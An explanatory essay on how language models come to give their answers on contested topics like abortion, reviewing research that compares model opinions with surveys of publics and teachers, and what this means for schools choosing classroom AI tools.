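# Whose values language models reflect on sensitive topics, and what to require of a classroom tool

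## How a classroom chatbot comes to give the answer it gives

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A classroom tool is a chatbot, tutor or lesson assistant built on such a model and supplied to a school. Most of what pupils type into these tools has an answer nobody disputes, such as the boiling point of ethanol or the past participle of a French verb, but some of it doesn't.

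If a 14-year-old asks the school's chatbot whether abortion should be legal, it might set out arguments on both sides, give only the law in the pupil's country, treat abortion as ordinary health care that some people object to, or tell the pupil to ask a teacher. Each of these replies reflects somebody's norms. Even referring the pupil to a teacher does, since many parents think a 14-year-old deserves a proper answer and many others think a machine shouldn't give one. It's hard to identify who decided on the reply, because it results from many choices by people who mostly never met and mostly weren't thinking about schools.

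### The text, and what a model learns from it

The first people to influence a model's answers are those who wrote its corpus, the text its developer trains it on. The corpus is mostly public web pages, along with books, news, reference works and computer code. On abortion, it includes campaign sites from both sides, court judgments, clinic leaflets, sermons, encyclopedia articles and many forum arguments. Nobody chose these writers to represent a population, so people who post every day have more influence than people who never post, and English text far outweighs Polish or Swahili.

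Data engineers at the developer then discard much of the collected text. They remove duplicates and spam, and often use a small scoring program to keep pages that resemble a sample of writing they consider good. They may also drop pages containing blocklisted words, which can remove frank sexual health advice along with pornography. They also decide which sources to repeat in training. Engineers make these decisions mostly for technical reasons, but each one changes which accounts of abortion remain, and experiments find that changing the training text can change a model's stance, its consistent tendency to support or oppose a position. A teacher can see almost none of this. Makers of the big commercial models tend to describe their training text in general terms, and when a research group releases a whole corpus, it is far too large for anyone to read.

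Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, turns the corpus into a model. The software cuts text into tokens (words or bits of words). For each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really did come next gets a higher probability. Written out, it minimises the average of

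−log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

over the whole corpus. Nothing in that formula refers to truth or fairness. A continuation earns a high probability by being the sort of thing that follows in documents of that sort.

This stage produces a base model, which isn't much like a chatbot. If the text so far reads like a clinic leaflet or a pastoral letter, the likely continuations read the same way. So it's a bit misleading to ask what a base model "thinks" about abortion. It can produce many different continuations, and the probability of each depends on the training corpus and the opening words.

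### Turning a text predictor into an assistant

Post-training is everything the developer does to a model after pretraining. The model's default answer, the one it gives when nobody has asked it to adopt a particular point of view, develops during this stage.

It usually begins with staff or contractors writing good replies to sample questions, or checking replies that another model has drafted. The developer then trains the model, in the same way as before, to predict those replies. If the examples on divisive subjects all open by noting that people disagree and then give each side a paragraph, the model will do the same for questions that no example covered.

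Preference training comes next. Paid raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, following guidelines that company staff have written. In the classic version, the developer uses these choices to train a second model that gives each answer a score, r, fitted so that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of one point means A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of two points about 88%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. (Some newer methods skip the separate scoring model and learn from the pairs directly.)

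On the abortion question, if 73% of raters prefer a survey of the arguments to an answer that calls abortion a right or a wrong, the survey scores about one point higher, and training pushes the model towards it. The other 27% may have been mostly religious, mostly young women, or mostly from one country, but a single score can't record that. The score is the same whether they were careless or had a considered moral objection. A teacher looking at the finished product usually can't tell who the raters were either, because developers seldom publish that information.

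Developers also write down principles for how their models should behave, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish theirs. A company can use such a document to brief raters, have a model grade answers against it, or train a model on the document itself. For a teacher, these documents are probably the most readable part of the process. In an afternoon, a teacher can learn from one how the company wants its model to handle contested political questions, but not whether the model actually does so.

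### What the supplier, the school and the pupil add

Most schools get a language model through a supplier, which shapes the model's answers mainly through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer or supplier gives the model before the user types anything. The software places this text ahead of the pupil's question, and the model predicts a reply to both together. A supplier might write that the user is between 11 and 16, that replies should be short, and that on political matters the tool should give the main positions without endorsing any. If the supplier changes two sentences, every school using the product may get a different kind of answer about abortion the next morning, with no new training and possibly no announcement. Suppliers can show schools the prompt, but many treat it as a trade secret.

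Some tools also look things up in curriculum documents. The supplier splits the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the closest passages and gives them to the model along with the question. For the 14-year-old's question, the search might find a religious studies unit on the sanctity of life or a biology page on pregnancy. These would lead to quite different replies, and the search software selects the passages, not the pupil or the model. A school can check at least this step fairly well, because teachers know the curriculum and can ask the supplier to show which passages the tool used.

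A supplier can also flag subjects or block them outright. Urquhart (2026), in *Choosing AI for your school?*, describes how this works in Aila, a lesson-planning assistant for teachers from Oak National Academy, a public body that provides free teaching resources in England. Aila follows Oak's own curriculum materials. If a lesson touches on something like discrimination, the teacher may see a short message about how the topic could affect particular pupils. Aila won't generate a lesson about self-harm, on the grounds that the subject needs specialist expertise. This is the supplier's account of its own product, written partly to show that Aila exceeds the government's safety standards, but a school can test it by asking for a lesson on abortion, for example, and seeing whether Aila flags or blocks it.

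The last influence on the answer is what the pupil types. Pupils working from the same worksheet could ask "Should abortion be legal?", "Why do people want to control women's bodies?" or "Is it wrong to kill unborn babies?", and each question resembles a different part of the training text. A question in Polish draws more heavily on what Polish speakers have written. Earlier messages also affect the answer, so a pupil who has mentioned going to Mass may get a different reply from one who hasn't. Pupils probably don't realise that their words made a difference, but a teacher can see all this if the tool keeps a record of conversations.

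A teacher cannot tell from a chatbot's answer what shaped it. A careful two-sided answer may reflect the raters' preferences, the company's principles, or one line in the system prompt that the supplier could delete next term. To find out which, someone has to change one of these, keep the others fixed, and ask the same question again.

### What counts as a sensitive topic

Abortion is a convenient example partly because it is sensitive in several ways at once.

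Some of the disagreement is about values. Menard (2026), in *Schools Should Judge AI by What Students Can Explain Without It*, imagines a civics class deciding whether a town should cut a bus route to save money. Two students can agree on exactly what the route costs and still disagree about whether the saving justifies leaving some people stranded. Similarly, two people can agree on every fact of foetal development and still disagree about what is owed to a foetus.

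Other disputes are about facts, but people divide over them by political loyalty. Examples are whether human activity is warming the climate, whether immigrants commit more crime than the native-born, and whether legal restrictions reduce the number of abortions. Evidence bears more directly on these questions than on the worth of a bus route, so giving both sides equal space can mislead. Presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence or argument strongly favours one is called false balance.

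Law or custom also restricts some subjects in schools, whether or not people disagree about them. Depending on the place, these may include sex, sexual orientation, religion, or the current government's record. A reply that would be unremarkable on an adult's phone could put a teacher in breach of a rule. Abortion raises all of these issues, so a single instruction such as "be balanced" is unlikely to cover it.

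### School use in late 2026

This affects most pupils in rich countries. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, included questions on AI chatbots in its 2025 round, which covered more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies (Cormann, 2026, *International launch of PISA 2025*). According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, on average across member countries, only 14% of students had never or almost never used a chatbot for the kinds of schoolwork the questions covered. About one in five used AI almost daily.

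In the United States, young people's use of AI for homework rose quickly during 2025. Between May and December, the share using it went from 30% to 46% in middle school and from 49% to 63% in high school, according to K-12 Dive's report on *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND. In Britain, the UK Safer Internet Centre surveyed 2,018 people aged 8 to 17 for *Smart tech, safe choices* (2026), and 97% used AI tools, according to the National Education Union's *Surveys show extraordinary scale of young people's use of AI tools*. The union's general secretary complained that the national curriculum has "only scant reference to AI".

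In spring 2026, 70% of American 13- to 17-year-olds used AI for schoolwork, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). Of those, 68% used general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, while 14% used a tutor such as Khanmigo, which is about one in ten of all teenagers. Some schools supply a general chatbot under their own settings, but many pupils must be getting the developer's default answer, unchanged by any school. Blocking chatbots at school has a limited effect. Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 44% had run into a block on a school network or device, and 59% of those switched to a device of their own.

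Children do ask AI about sensitive subjects. In March, Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 and found that 89% of those aged 13 to 15 use AI. Of these users, 60% had asked it for information or advice about their health or body. Such a conversation could lead to whether abortion should be legal, which is a different kind of question.

School policy lags behind all this. Menard cites a June 2026 NPR/Ipsos poll in which just one teacher in three reported that their school had formal rules for how pupils use AI. Ipsos' release, *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students' critical thinking* (2026), confirms the figure, giving 33% from interviews with 545 American schoolteachers between 27 April and 5 May, with a margin of error of five points. On a different question, 52% said their school had offered no guidance or that they weren't sure what it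 was. The 33% should be read with some caution, because the published answers in Ipsos' full results, *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), were only yes and no, with no "don't know". The 65% who answered no therefore probably include teachers whose school has a policy they've never heard of, though such a policy may not help a pupil with a question about abortion much more than having none.

The same results show that classroom use is still patchy. While 44% of teachers said their school provides AI software for teachers, only 21% said it provides it for students. In a typical week, 56% reported no student use of AI in their classroom, and 14% reported it every day. But of the 62% of teachers who had used AI in their work, 69% had used it to help make study guides, quizzes or other classroom materials. So roughly four in ten teachers could pass on a model's framing of a subject through a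 printed worksheet, even if their pupils never use a chatbot.

In a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public-school teachers, 18% had received formal guidance from administrators on how to use AI tools, 48% had only informal guidance and 34% had none (Ash and Senseman, 2026, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*). *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that 37 states have published official advice, and describes schools moving from bans towards supervised experiment. One teacher in Charleston, South Carolina, planned to use examples of AI bias to start class discussions. But Gaines (2026), in *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy*, calls the research on how AI can help students extremely limited.

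It's also unclear how many pupils have learned to question what they read. Across OECD countries, about six in ten said they had been asked in lessons to assess the quality of AI-generated information, with disadvantaged students less likely to say so. In the United States, 51% of children in Common Sense Media's March survey had heard from their school or a teacher about how to tell whether AI information is accurate. In Common Sense Media's later survey of teenagers, only 26% said a teacher had ever discussed it in class. The surveys differed in ages and wording, which may explain much of the gap, but the gap is still a reason not to rely heavily on any one of these percentages.

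None of these surveys shows what the chatbots told anyone about abortion, migration or a government's record. Examining those answers means returning to the 14-year-old's question and asking whose values the reply reflects, how those values got there, and by what standard a school should judge whether the reply is good enough.

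## What it means for a model to reflect a community's values

Suppose the chatbot tells the 14-year-old that abortion should be legal early in pregnancy and restricted later, and a parent complains that the school has bought a tool with liberal values. The parent could mean at least four things.

The complaint might be that the tool's answers match liberal opinion, so that a pollster who asked it the same questions many times would get about the spread of answers that liberals give. It might be that the tool can voice liberal opinions on request, which most people wouldn't mind in itself, or that it favours them by default. Or the parent might think the model holds values of its own, meaning something stable inside it that produces the same judgments in many kinds of settings and is hard to change.

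People easily confuse these claims, but one can be true without the other. If a town splits evenly over abortion, a model that supports legal abortion in half its answers and opposes it in the other half matches the town's views perfectly and favours neither side. If support then rose to 55%, a model that supported legal abortion every time would favour the majority's view but match the town badly, because it would leave out the other 45%.

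A model that can explain Catholic teaching on abortion has learned what Catholics write about it, and this ability is useful in a religious studies lesson. But the model won't necessarily give a Catholic answer when a pupil asks a plain question. A default answer that never varies doesn't necessarily show that the model has values of its own either, since the answer may come from the system prompt.

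### Scoring a model against an opinion poll

Much of the research starts with matching, because polls make it measurable. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The subjects ranged from abortion to automation. Pew had recorded details about its respondents, so the researchers could work out how each of 60 groups had answered, including Democrats, widowed people, people over 65 and frequent churchgoers.

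A model assigns a probability to each answer to a survey question, whereas a person picks one. One Pew question asks how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The researchers gave the model the question with its lettered options and recorded the probability that each letter would come next. Told to answer as a Democrat, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 put about 55% on "a great deal", 45% on "a fair amount" and almost nothing on the other two options.

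To compare the model's spread of answers with a group's, they used the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work it takes to turn one spread into the other, counting both how much has to move and how many options it has to move past. Opinion alignment on a question is then

1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (number of options − 1)

and the overall score is the average across questions. Dividing by the number of options minus one, the largest distance possible, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

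Say a question has three options: "a lot", "some" and "not at all". A group answers 50%, 30% and 20%, while the model gives 10%, 30% and 60%. Turning the group's answers into the model's means moving 40% of them two steps, from "a lot" to "not at all". The distance is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the alignment is 1 − 0.8/2 = 0.6.

The score sensibly takes the order of the answer options into account. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" should lose fewer points than one that answers "not at all". But the score behaves oddly when we compare other hypothetical models with the same group.

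| The model's answers | Distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Always the group's most popular answer (100 / 0 / 0) | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Always the middle option (0 / 100 / 0) | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Picks at random (33 / 33 / 33) | 0.3 | 0.85 |

The random model scores much higher because its answers are spread out like the group's, even though they express no view on the question. So a high alignment score alone can't show that a model favours a group. The score becomes informative when compared with another, such as the same model's score against a rival group.

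### What the scores showed, then and since

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and a smaller developer, AI21 Labs. All nine are long out of date, so the results are historical, but they shaped most later work. All 60 groups were closer in opinion to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most of the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

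In the best-known finding, the base models came closest to the views of people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came closest to the views of people who were liberal, well educated, on high incomes and mostly not religious. Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that this group resembled OpenAI's description of its raters, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. The resemblance suggests that the raters may have influenced the results, but the models also differed in other ways. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed much like the base models, so this kind of training doesn't affect every model the same way.

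It also narrowed the answers. On most questions text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%. The researchers also compared it with an exaggerated version of each group, in which nearly everyone gives the group's most common answer. It matched the exaggerated liberals and moderates much better than the real ones. So it favoured the typical liberal answer but matched actual liberals rather poorly, since they disagree among themselves. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which uses the same survey data, includes a related warning that comparing only majority answers can make two groups look further apart than they are.

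The researchers also tested steerability, which is how far a model's answers move when someone asks it to speak for a particular group. They used 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group, but they had started closer to some groups than others, and those gaps remained. The models' lean also varied by subject. Even the more liberal OpenAI models gave answers closer to conservatives' on religion.

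A newer figure suggests that the lean has persisted but is modest on average. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 when compared with Democrats and 0.662 when compared with Republicans. On a four-option question, that gap of 0.047 is about a seventh of one step. But the scores are averaged over about 1,500 questions, many of them not especially partisan, so the gaps on guns or abortion could be much larger.

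How well a model matches people also depends a lot on who built it. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) covers the scoring models that developers use in preference training. The best of these scored 0.93 for its match with the combined views of one set of survey respondents, and the worst scored 0.73. Scores depended more on the scoring model than on the demographic group it was compared with. The order of the groups, from best matched to worst, varied less between models. A claim about whose views AI reflects should therefore name the model.

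### From American groups to whole countries

OpinionQA covers only Americans. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2024) compares five OpenAI models with 107 countries and territories, using ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, a well-known chart of world cultures. One axis of the map runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional values to secular values, which are associated with acceptance of abortion and divorce.

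All five models leaned towards self-expression. GPT-4o was very close to Finland, at a distance of 0.20 on the map, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden. The models differed more on the axis that bears on abortion, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average.

The researchers told each model that it was "an average human being" (or a "typical person", a "world citizen" and so on) answering a survey, so the answers aren't quite the models' defaults. The result could mean that GPT-4o favours Nordic values, or that it has a skewed picture of what people in general think. These are different faults, though a school might object to either.

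The researchers then told the models which country this average person came from. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, so it could express Jordanian values rather well even though its ordinary answers were far from them. But its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so naming Finland made its answers less like those of Finns. Overall, naming the country brought GPT-4o closer in 71% of cases and cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. This helps, but a supplier couldn't count on it for any particular country.

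In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested these ways of asking separately on more recent models. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international study of people's beliefs, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. In one version they only asked in a country's language. In others they had the user mention being from the country, told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked it to predict what someone from there would answer.

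For GPT-5.4, using the local language moved the answers very slightly away from what speakers of that language had told the survey (by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1). Mentioning the user's country moved them 0.007 closer to that country's answers, asking for role-play moved them 0.031 closer, and asking for a prediction moved them 0.073 closer. The starting gap was about 0.34, so even prediction closed only about a fifth of it. Part of the gap was impossible to close because the researchers compared a single answer from the model with the whole spread of answers from a country. The model matched a country's opinions best when asked to predict them and worst when the cue was the language of the question. On average, a pupil who types in Arabic shouldn't expect an answer closer to what Arabic speakers think. *Clash of Languages* (2026) adds that the effect of language on political answers varies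 by topic, and that no language has a fixed political lean.

The models were good at predicting how religious a country is but much weaker on trust in institutions, fair elections and corruption. GPT-5.4 missed the Chinese public's unusually high trust in institutions and overstated India's. A pupil's question about how people in another country see their government falls in this weaker area. A locally built model won't necessarily do better. Jais, a small model made for Arabic, did worse than all four of the big commercial models at matching the views of Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans once the prompt named the country.

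Models have had similar trouble in other studies that asked them to represent people's views. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the values that models attributed to different countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale, unlike the countries' actual values. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026), models trained to answer as individual Swiss candidates, German parties and American voters did worse on centrist and right-wing profiles and had difficulty with neutral positions. In a classroom debate exercise, a tool may therefore argue one side less faithfully than the other.

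In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim, that models hold values of their own. They queried each of 106 models 150,000 times and compared the results with about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey, using ten basic values such as tradition, power and self-direction. The models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range. Most were further from their nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other, a distance of 0.484. Of 21 models they examined in detail, 11 varied less in their answers than the least varied national population.

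This is compatible with the finding that GPT-4o's values are very close to Finland's. A model can sit next to a country on a map with two axes and still differ from it when compared on ten, and even the nearest country may be far away. Zhang and colleagues also took into account how varied the answers were, which an average position ignores.

Researchers disagree about whether the cluster amounts to "values". Zhang and colleagues argue that it does, because a model's answers fluctuate around a centre that resists correction. Part of their evidence is that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept giving the same wrong answers when asked to guess the emoji in a tweet, which shows persistent errors about emoji but not obviously a moral outlook. Santurkar and colleagues wrote that they don't see models as having opinions, only as reflecting those of the people who shaped them. A stable pattern of answers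 fits either description. For a school, the pattern itself and whether anyone can change it probably matter more than whether it counts as values.

### A model compared with education experts

General surveys leave out most of what teachers argue about. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a panel of experts on what an AI system in a school should be like.

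First, ten experts from fields such as educational science and computer science held a workshop that led to 48 principles. A panel of 23 then rated each principle from 1 to 9, and 17 of them answered again after seeing how the group had voted. A principle counted as agreed if at least 70% of the panel gave it an 8 or 9 and the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point. In the main vote, 29 principles passed, including all seven about how learning works, such as letting pupils discover ideas for themselves and treating mistakes as useful. None of the four about emotional and aesthetic experience passed.

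For each principle, Autenrieth then wrote one short scenario in which the AI follows it, one neutral scenario and one in which the AI goes against it. That made 144 scenarios and 10,296 possible pairs. GPT-5.1 chose between the two scenarios in each pair ten times, five times in each order, for a total of 102,960 choices. It could reply only "A" or "B".

The choices were remarkably orderly. If a model prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it ought to prefer X to Z, a property called transitivity. In 10,000 randomly chosen sets of three scenarios, GPT-5.1 broke the rule 22 times, so it kept to it 99.78% of the time. Coin-flipping would manage 75%, because three choices can fall in eight ways and only two of those go round in a circle. Autenrieth also fitted a score to every scenario, using the formula

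probability of choosing X over Y = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

where μ is a scenario's average score, σ is how much that score varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. The fitted scores predicted the preferred scenario in 92.79% of pairs.

The highest score, +6.62, went to a tool that adapts automatically for a pupil with poor eyesight. Marking what is scientific consensus and what is opinion scored +5.15. Portraying Western culture as superior scored by far the lowest, at −9.65. This last score is a useful check on the cultural map, because it suggests that having values like Finland's doesn't mean ranking the West above everyone else, and may well mean the reverse.

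GPT-5.1 mostly chose as the experts would have when they agreed, but it took a side when they disagreed. On emotional support, 8 of the 17 experts in the last round wanted the AI to notice stress and refer the pupil to a person, 8 thought both this and direct support were appropriate, and only 1 preferred direct support alone. Yet GPT-5.1 chose scenarios about emotional experience in 60% of their comparisons, more than for any other topic. The experts also split over whether an AI should pass on values or stay neutral: 5 favored passing them on, 3 favored neutrality and 9 wanted some of each. GPT-5.1 firmly rejected false balance (−6.28).

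Some of the pattern follows from the study's design. Where experts split, any decisive answer will diverge from some of them, and a model that may reply only "A" or "B" can express indecision only by varying its answer. The 60% is also hard to interpret because it averages over scenarios that go against the principles as well as ones that follow them, so a topic would score well if the scenarios that go against its principles were mild. Rejecting false balance is also different from taking a side on values. A teacher could insist that pupils hear the scientific consensus on climate change and still say nothing about what governments should do.

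The orderliness may also be partly due to easy contrasts. Most people would rank "adapts for a blind pupil" above "sorts children by cultural background" without contradicting themselves. Still, the study shows fairly well that GPT-5.1, when asked in German in December 2025, had consistent preferences about teaching, and that these were close to the preferences of a panel of German-speaking specialists. That panel wasn't a cross-section of parents or even of teachers. When its members ranked four profiles for an AI system, none put the achievement-oriented one first, and 82% put it last.

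### Models compared with teachers in 55 countries

In a much larger study, *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can represent the views of the teaching profession. They used data from TALIS, the OECD's international survey of teachers, in which 278,383 teachers rated ten statements about AI in education from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Five statements were about benefits, such as help with lesson plans, and five were about risks, such as cheating or the reinforcement of pupils' misconceptions.

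Teachers' views differ a great deal by country. Teachers in Vietnam, Uzbekistan, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan saw large benefits and small risks. Teachers in France and most Nordic countries saw smaller benefits and larger risks, and those in the United States, Australia and New Zealand rated both fairly high.

The researchers gave the same statements to Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Grok 4 Fast, each with extended reasoning and with little or none, which made eight set-ups. They ran each one ten times and told the model that it was a schoolteacher. All the models overstated the benefits, scoring near or above the most enthusiastic country. Most overstated the risks as well, and GPT-5.2 went beyond the most worried country. Only Grok without reasoning got the average level of risk right. Together the models described a teacher who is very excited and very worried about AI, a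 combination the survey didn't find in any country. (It does sound like a lot of what people write about AI online, and Tao and colleagues suspect public discourse as one source.)

Naming the teacher's country did little to bring the models' answers closer to teachers' views. Gemini with reasoning improved most, with its average error on benefits falling from 0.56 to 0.50 on a four-point scale. Claude with reasoning got worse, from 0.33 to 0.38. Most of the models gave nearly the same answer for every country. Gemini put the countries in roughly the right order on benefits, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. It correctly rated Vietnamese teachers as keener than French ones, but its estimates of how keen each group was were inaccurate. Reasoning had no consistent effect. It brought Gemini's answers closer to teachers' on benefits and moved them further away on risks.

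The researchers questioned the models in English, while the teachers had answered in their own languages, which may explain some of the flattening. The survey averages also leave out teachers who answered "I don't know". Even so, eight set-ups from four companies erred in much the same direction when compared with an unusually good sample of teachers. The subject is narrow, but a head who asks a chatbot how staff are likely to feel about the school's new AI tool may get an answer that doesn't reflect the views of any school's staff.

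Comparing this study with Autenrieth's shows again why the claims need separating, since neither result predicts the other. GPT-5.1 chose much as a panel of education experts would when nobody told it whom to speak for, while GPT-5.2 misrepresented teachers when told to speak for them.

### Do the tests create the opinions they find?

Critics argue that asking a chatbot survey questions and making it reply with one letter produces the opinions the test is meant to discover. Pupils don't usually question a chatbot this way.

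*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements and no neutral option. Researchers had often used the quiz to place chatbots on the political spectrum, and in 10 of the 12 earlier papers they had forced the model to pick an answer. When Röttger and colleagues dropped that requirement, all ten models failed to pick an option for roughly a quarter of the statements or more, and four never picked one. In a sample of 100 such replies, 63 argued both sides, which many schools would want on an open question but the quiz cannot record.

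Small changes of wording also affected the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its thoughts, but disagreed when asked for its view. Across ten near-identical wordings, it contradicted itself like this on 23 of the 62 statements. The researchers then asked for blog posts and opinion pieces instead of multiple-choice answers. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and a model from the French company Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched in the opposite direction on any statement. Random noise would have produced switches in both directions, so the change of format probably caused the shift.

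Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much the same with cultural surveys. When they reversed the order of the options, or asked for a number instead of words, the answers of five leading models often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. They also tested a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o did seem to rank lives by country when it had no neutral option, but once the researchers added "no preference", it chose that for every pair of countries.

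That is a serious problem for Autenrieth's study, which used the same kind of forced choice. Swapping the order of the scenarios addresses a different source of error. Nobody knows how many of GPT-5.1's preferences would remain if it could answer "no preference". The extreme ones probably would, since it's hard to imagine a current model giving that answer about a lesson on Western superiority. The finer rankings might not, and those include some of the contested questions that the study's main claim is about.

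*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced-choice tests as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites earlier work in which models' political lean kept the same direction across different tests. This is a reasonable argument for using the tests to compare models, but weaker evidence of what pupils will read, because the tests share a format that could distort all their results in the same way.

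There is more persuasive evidence that models are steadier when they make decisions than when they describe themselves. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording a values questionnaire changed the results by 9.3% on a standard measure of variation, while rewording practical scenarios changed them by 2.5%. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), paraphrasing medical cases flipped fewer than 9% of three leading models' recommendations, compared with 3% when the researchers reran the same case. The models also stayed consistent when the researchers removed the instruction to choose. These choices do not look random, although the ranking of values that the researchers inferred was less stable than the decisions, and results from medicine may not apply to teaching.

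However, a model that answers consistently in one setting may not do so in another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that researchers introduced forced pairwise choices because questionnaires gave unstable results, and that one such method was 97% consistent when the options were swapped. But the paper argues that measured preferences change with the context in which the model is deployed. That should worry schools, because a system prompt about 11-year-olds changes the context in this way.

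Adding a neutral option doesn't reveal what a model really values either. Post-training may have taught GPT-4o that "no preference" is the acceptable reply when someone asks whose life is worth more, and the model might still treat people differently in a task that doesn't raise the question. Khan and colleagues caution that their results don't make cultural testing fundamentally invalid. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) shows that the choice of method can make a model look more or less like people than it is. Libovický also points out that a person's view on one question helps to predict their view on another, a pattern that average scores miss. A model can match the population's average on every question without reproducing this pattern, in which case its answers taken together don't resemble those of any actual person.

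The critique weakens claims about a model's exact position, its answer to a single question or its true beliefs more than it weakens broad comparisons. The main pattern held when Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with different layouts and option orders, and when Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings for the models after GPT-3. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, rewording moved the two models by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same quiz, but both models stayed in its left-libertarian quarter.

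### Which communities a classroom tool resembles

On social and moral questions, the model behind a classroom tool probably gives default answers closer to those of educated, fairly secular, socially liberal people in rich Western countries than to those of religious conservatives or of most people in the Middle East and Africa. Studies using different surveys and several generations of models find the same lean, so its direction is reasonably secure, but its size is uncertain. The evidence also comes disproportionately from OpenAI's models, and developers have released newer models since. It supports only a claim about which groups the answers are closer to, because few of these models match any real population well. The average lean can also reverse on a particular subject, as it did on religion in the OpinionQA results.

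On how to teach, the best available evidence suggests that one model's views resemble those of a panel of German-speaking education specialists who favour discovery over drill. Parents who want direct instruction and regular tests could reasonably feel that the tool wasn't built with them in mind. On what teachers think about AI, the models don't resemble teachers in any country.

There is a little evidence from teaching. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026), which tested models on Nepal's school curriculum, warns of tutors that explain the world through foreign concepts, units and norms. A pupil can meet another community's assumptions in a maths word problem as well as in an answer about abortion. Opinion surveys would miss this, and developers' tests of even-handedness on political questions probably would too.

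Both of the larger education studies tested the models directly, without a supplier's system prompt, curriculum search or topic blocks. Röttger and colleagues advise making "local rather than global claims" about a model's values. For a school, that means claims about how its own product answers questions worded the way its pupils word them. A school can use a published score to estimate which way the answers will lean, but not to predict what a 14-year-old will read.

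## What is in the training text, and how closely models follow it

People who notice that chatbots lean left often blame the training text. The usual argument goes:

1. The text that developers train models on leans left.
2. The models lean left too.
3. So the text explains the models' lean.

*The Hidden Bias* (2025) is a typical case. All the models it tested scored as left-libertarian on the Political Compass quiz, and the paper named the training data as the likely cause without testing that explanation.

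The second premise is fairly well supported, although *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the first tests overstated the lean. The first premise is harder to check because most developers keep their corpora private. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A corpus and a model can lean the same way because one shaped the other, or because most English text and most models lean that way for some other reason.

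### Counting left and right in the training text

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check of the first premise. The researchers have since revised it with newer models. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because the three models' training texts are public and don't overlap. They randomly sampled between about 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each pretraining corpus, leaving out code, mathematics and anything not in English. For OLMo 3 they could also examine two sets of post-training data, the example answers and the pairs of better and worse answers.

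Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, then labelled every document left, right or neutral. If only one model detected a lean, the document received that model's label. If they chose opposite sides, it received Gemma's. Most of the documents labelled neutral had no political content, such as Python exercises and football reports, and the rest were political but took no side.

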